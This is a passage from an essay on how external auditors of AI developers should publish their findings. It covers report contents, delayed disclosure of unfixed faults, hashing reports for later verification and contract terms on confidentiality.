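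Besides the totals, the public version should contain the exact claim, the criteria, the period and types of system covered, the requests that the developer refused, and the auditor's financial ties to the developer. It can leave out how a fault worked until the developer has fixed it or a deadline has passed. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days before publishing such details, and a developer that controls its own systems should rarely need longer.

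The hardest case is a serious fault that the developer hasn't fixed. The auditor shouldn't sign an unqualified opinion while keeping the fault secret, even with good motives, because readers would rely on a statement the auditor knows is misleading. A qualified opinion that mentions a serious weakness in approvals, without saying which system has it, is usually safe enough. If even that would lead an attacker to the fault, the auditor can tell the board at once and delay the report for a few weeks. In the meantime, the auditor should mark any earlier opinion on the same controls as suspended. The suspension hints that something is wrong, but an intruder would still have to find the fault.

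The auditor can publish a hash of the full report on the day of signing. If the developer or a regulator releases the report years later, anyone can check that it hasn't been changed. To allow for partial release, the auditor can hash each chapter separately, adding a random value to each, as with log entries.

The contract determines what the auditor may publish. Reuters saw one under which an evaluator can't include confidential information in a report without the developer's consent. A developer could argue that the number of unapproved keys is confidential, so the contract should say that the type of opinion, the totals and the limits on the work never are. Apollo's reports on OpenAI will include the questions that Apollo couldn't assess, according to thezvi. A developer should let the auditor see a draft corrected for factual errors. The auditor should record every change made at the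 developer's request, so that the board can see whether the opinion changed from "adverse" to "qualified" after the draft.
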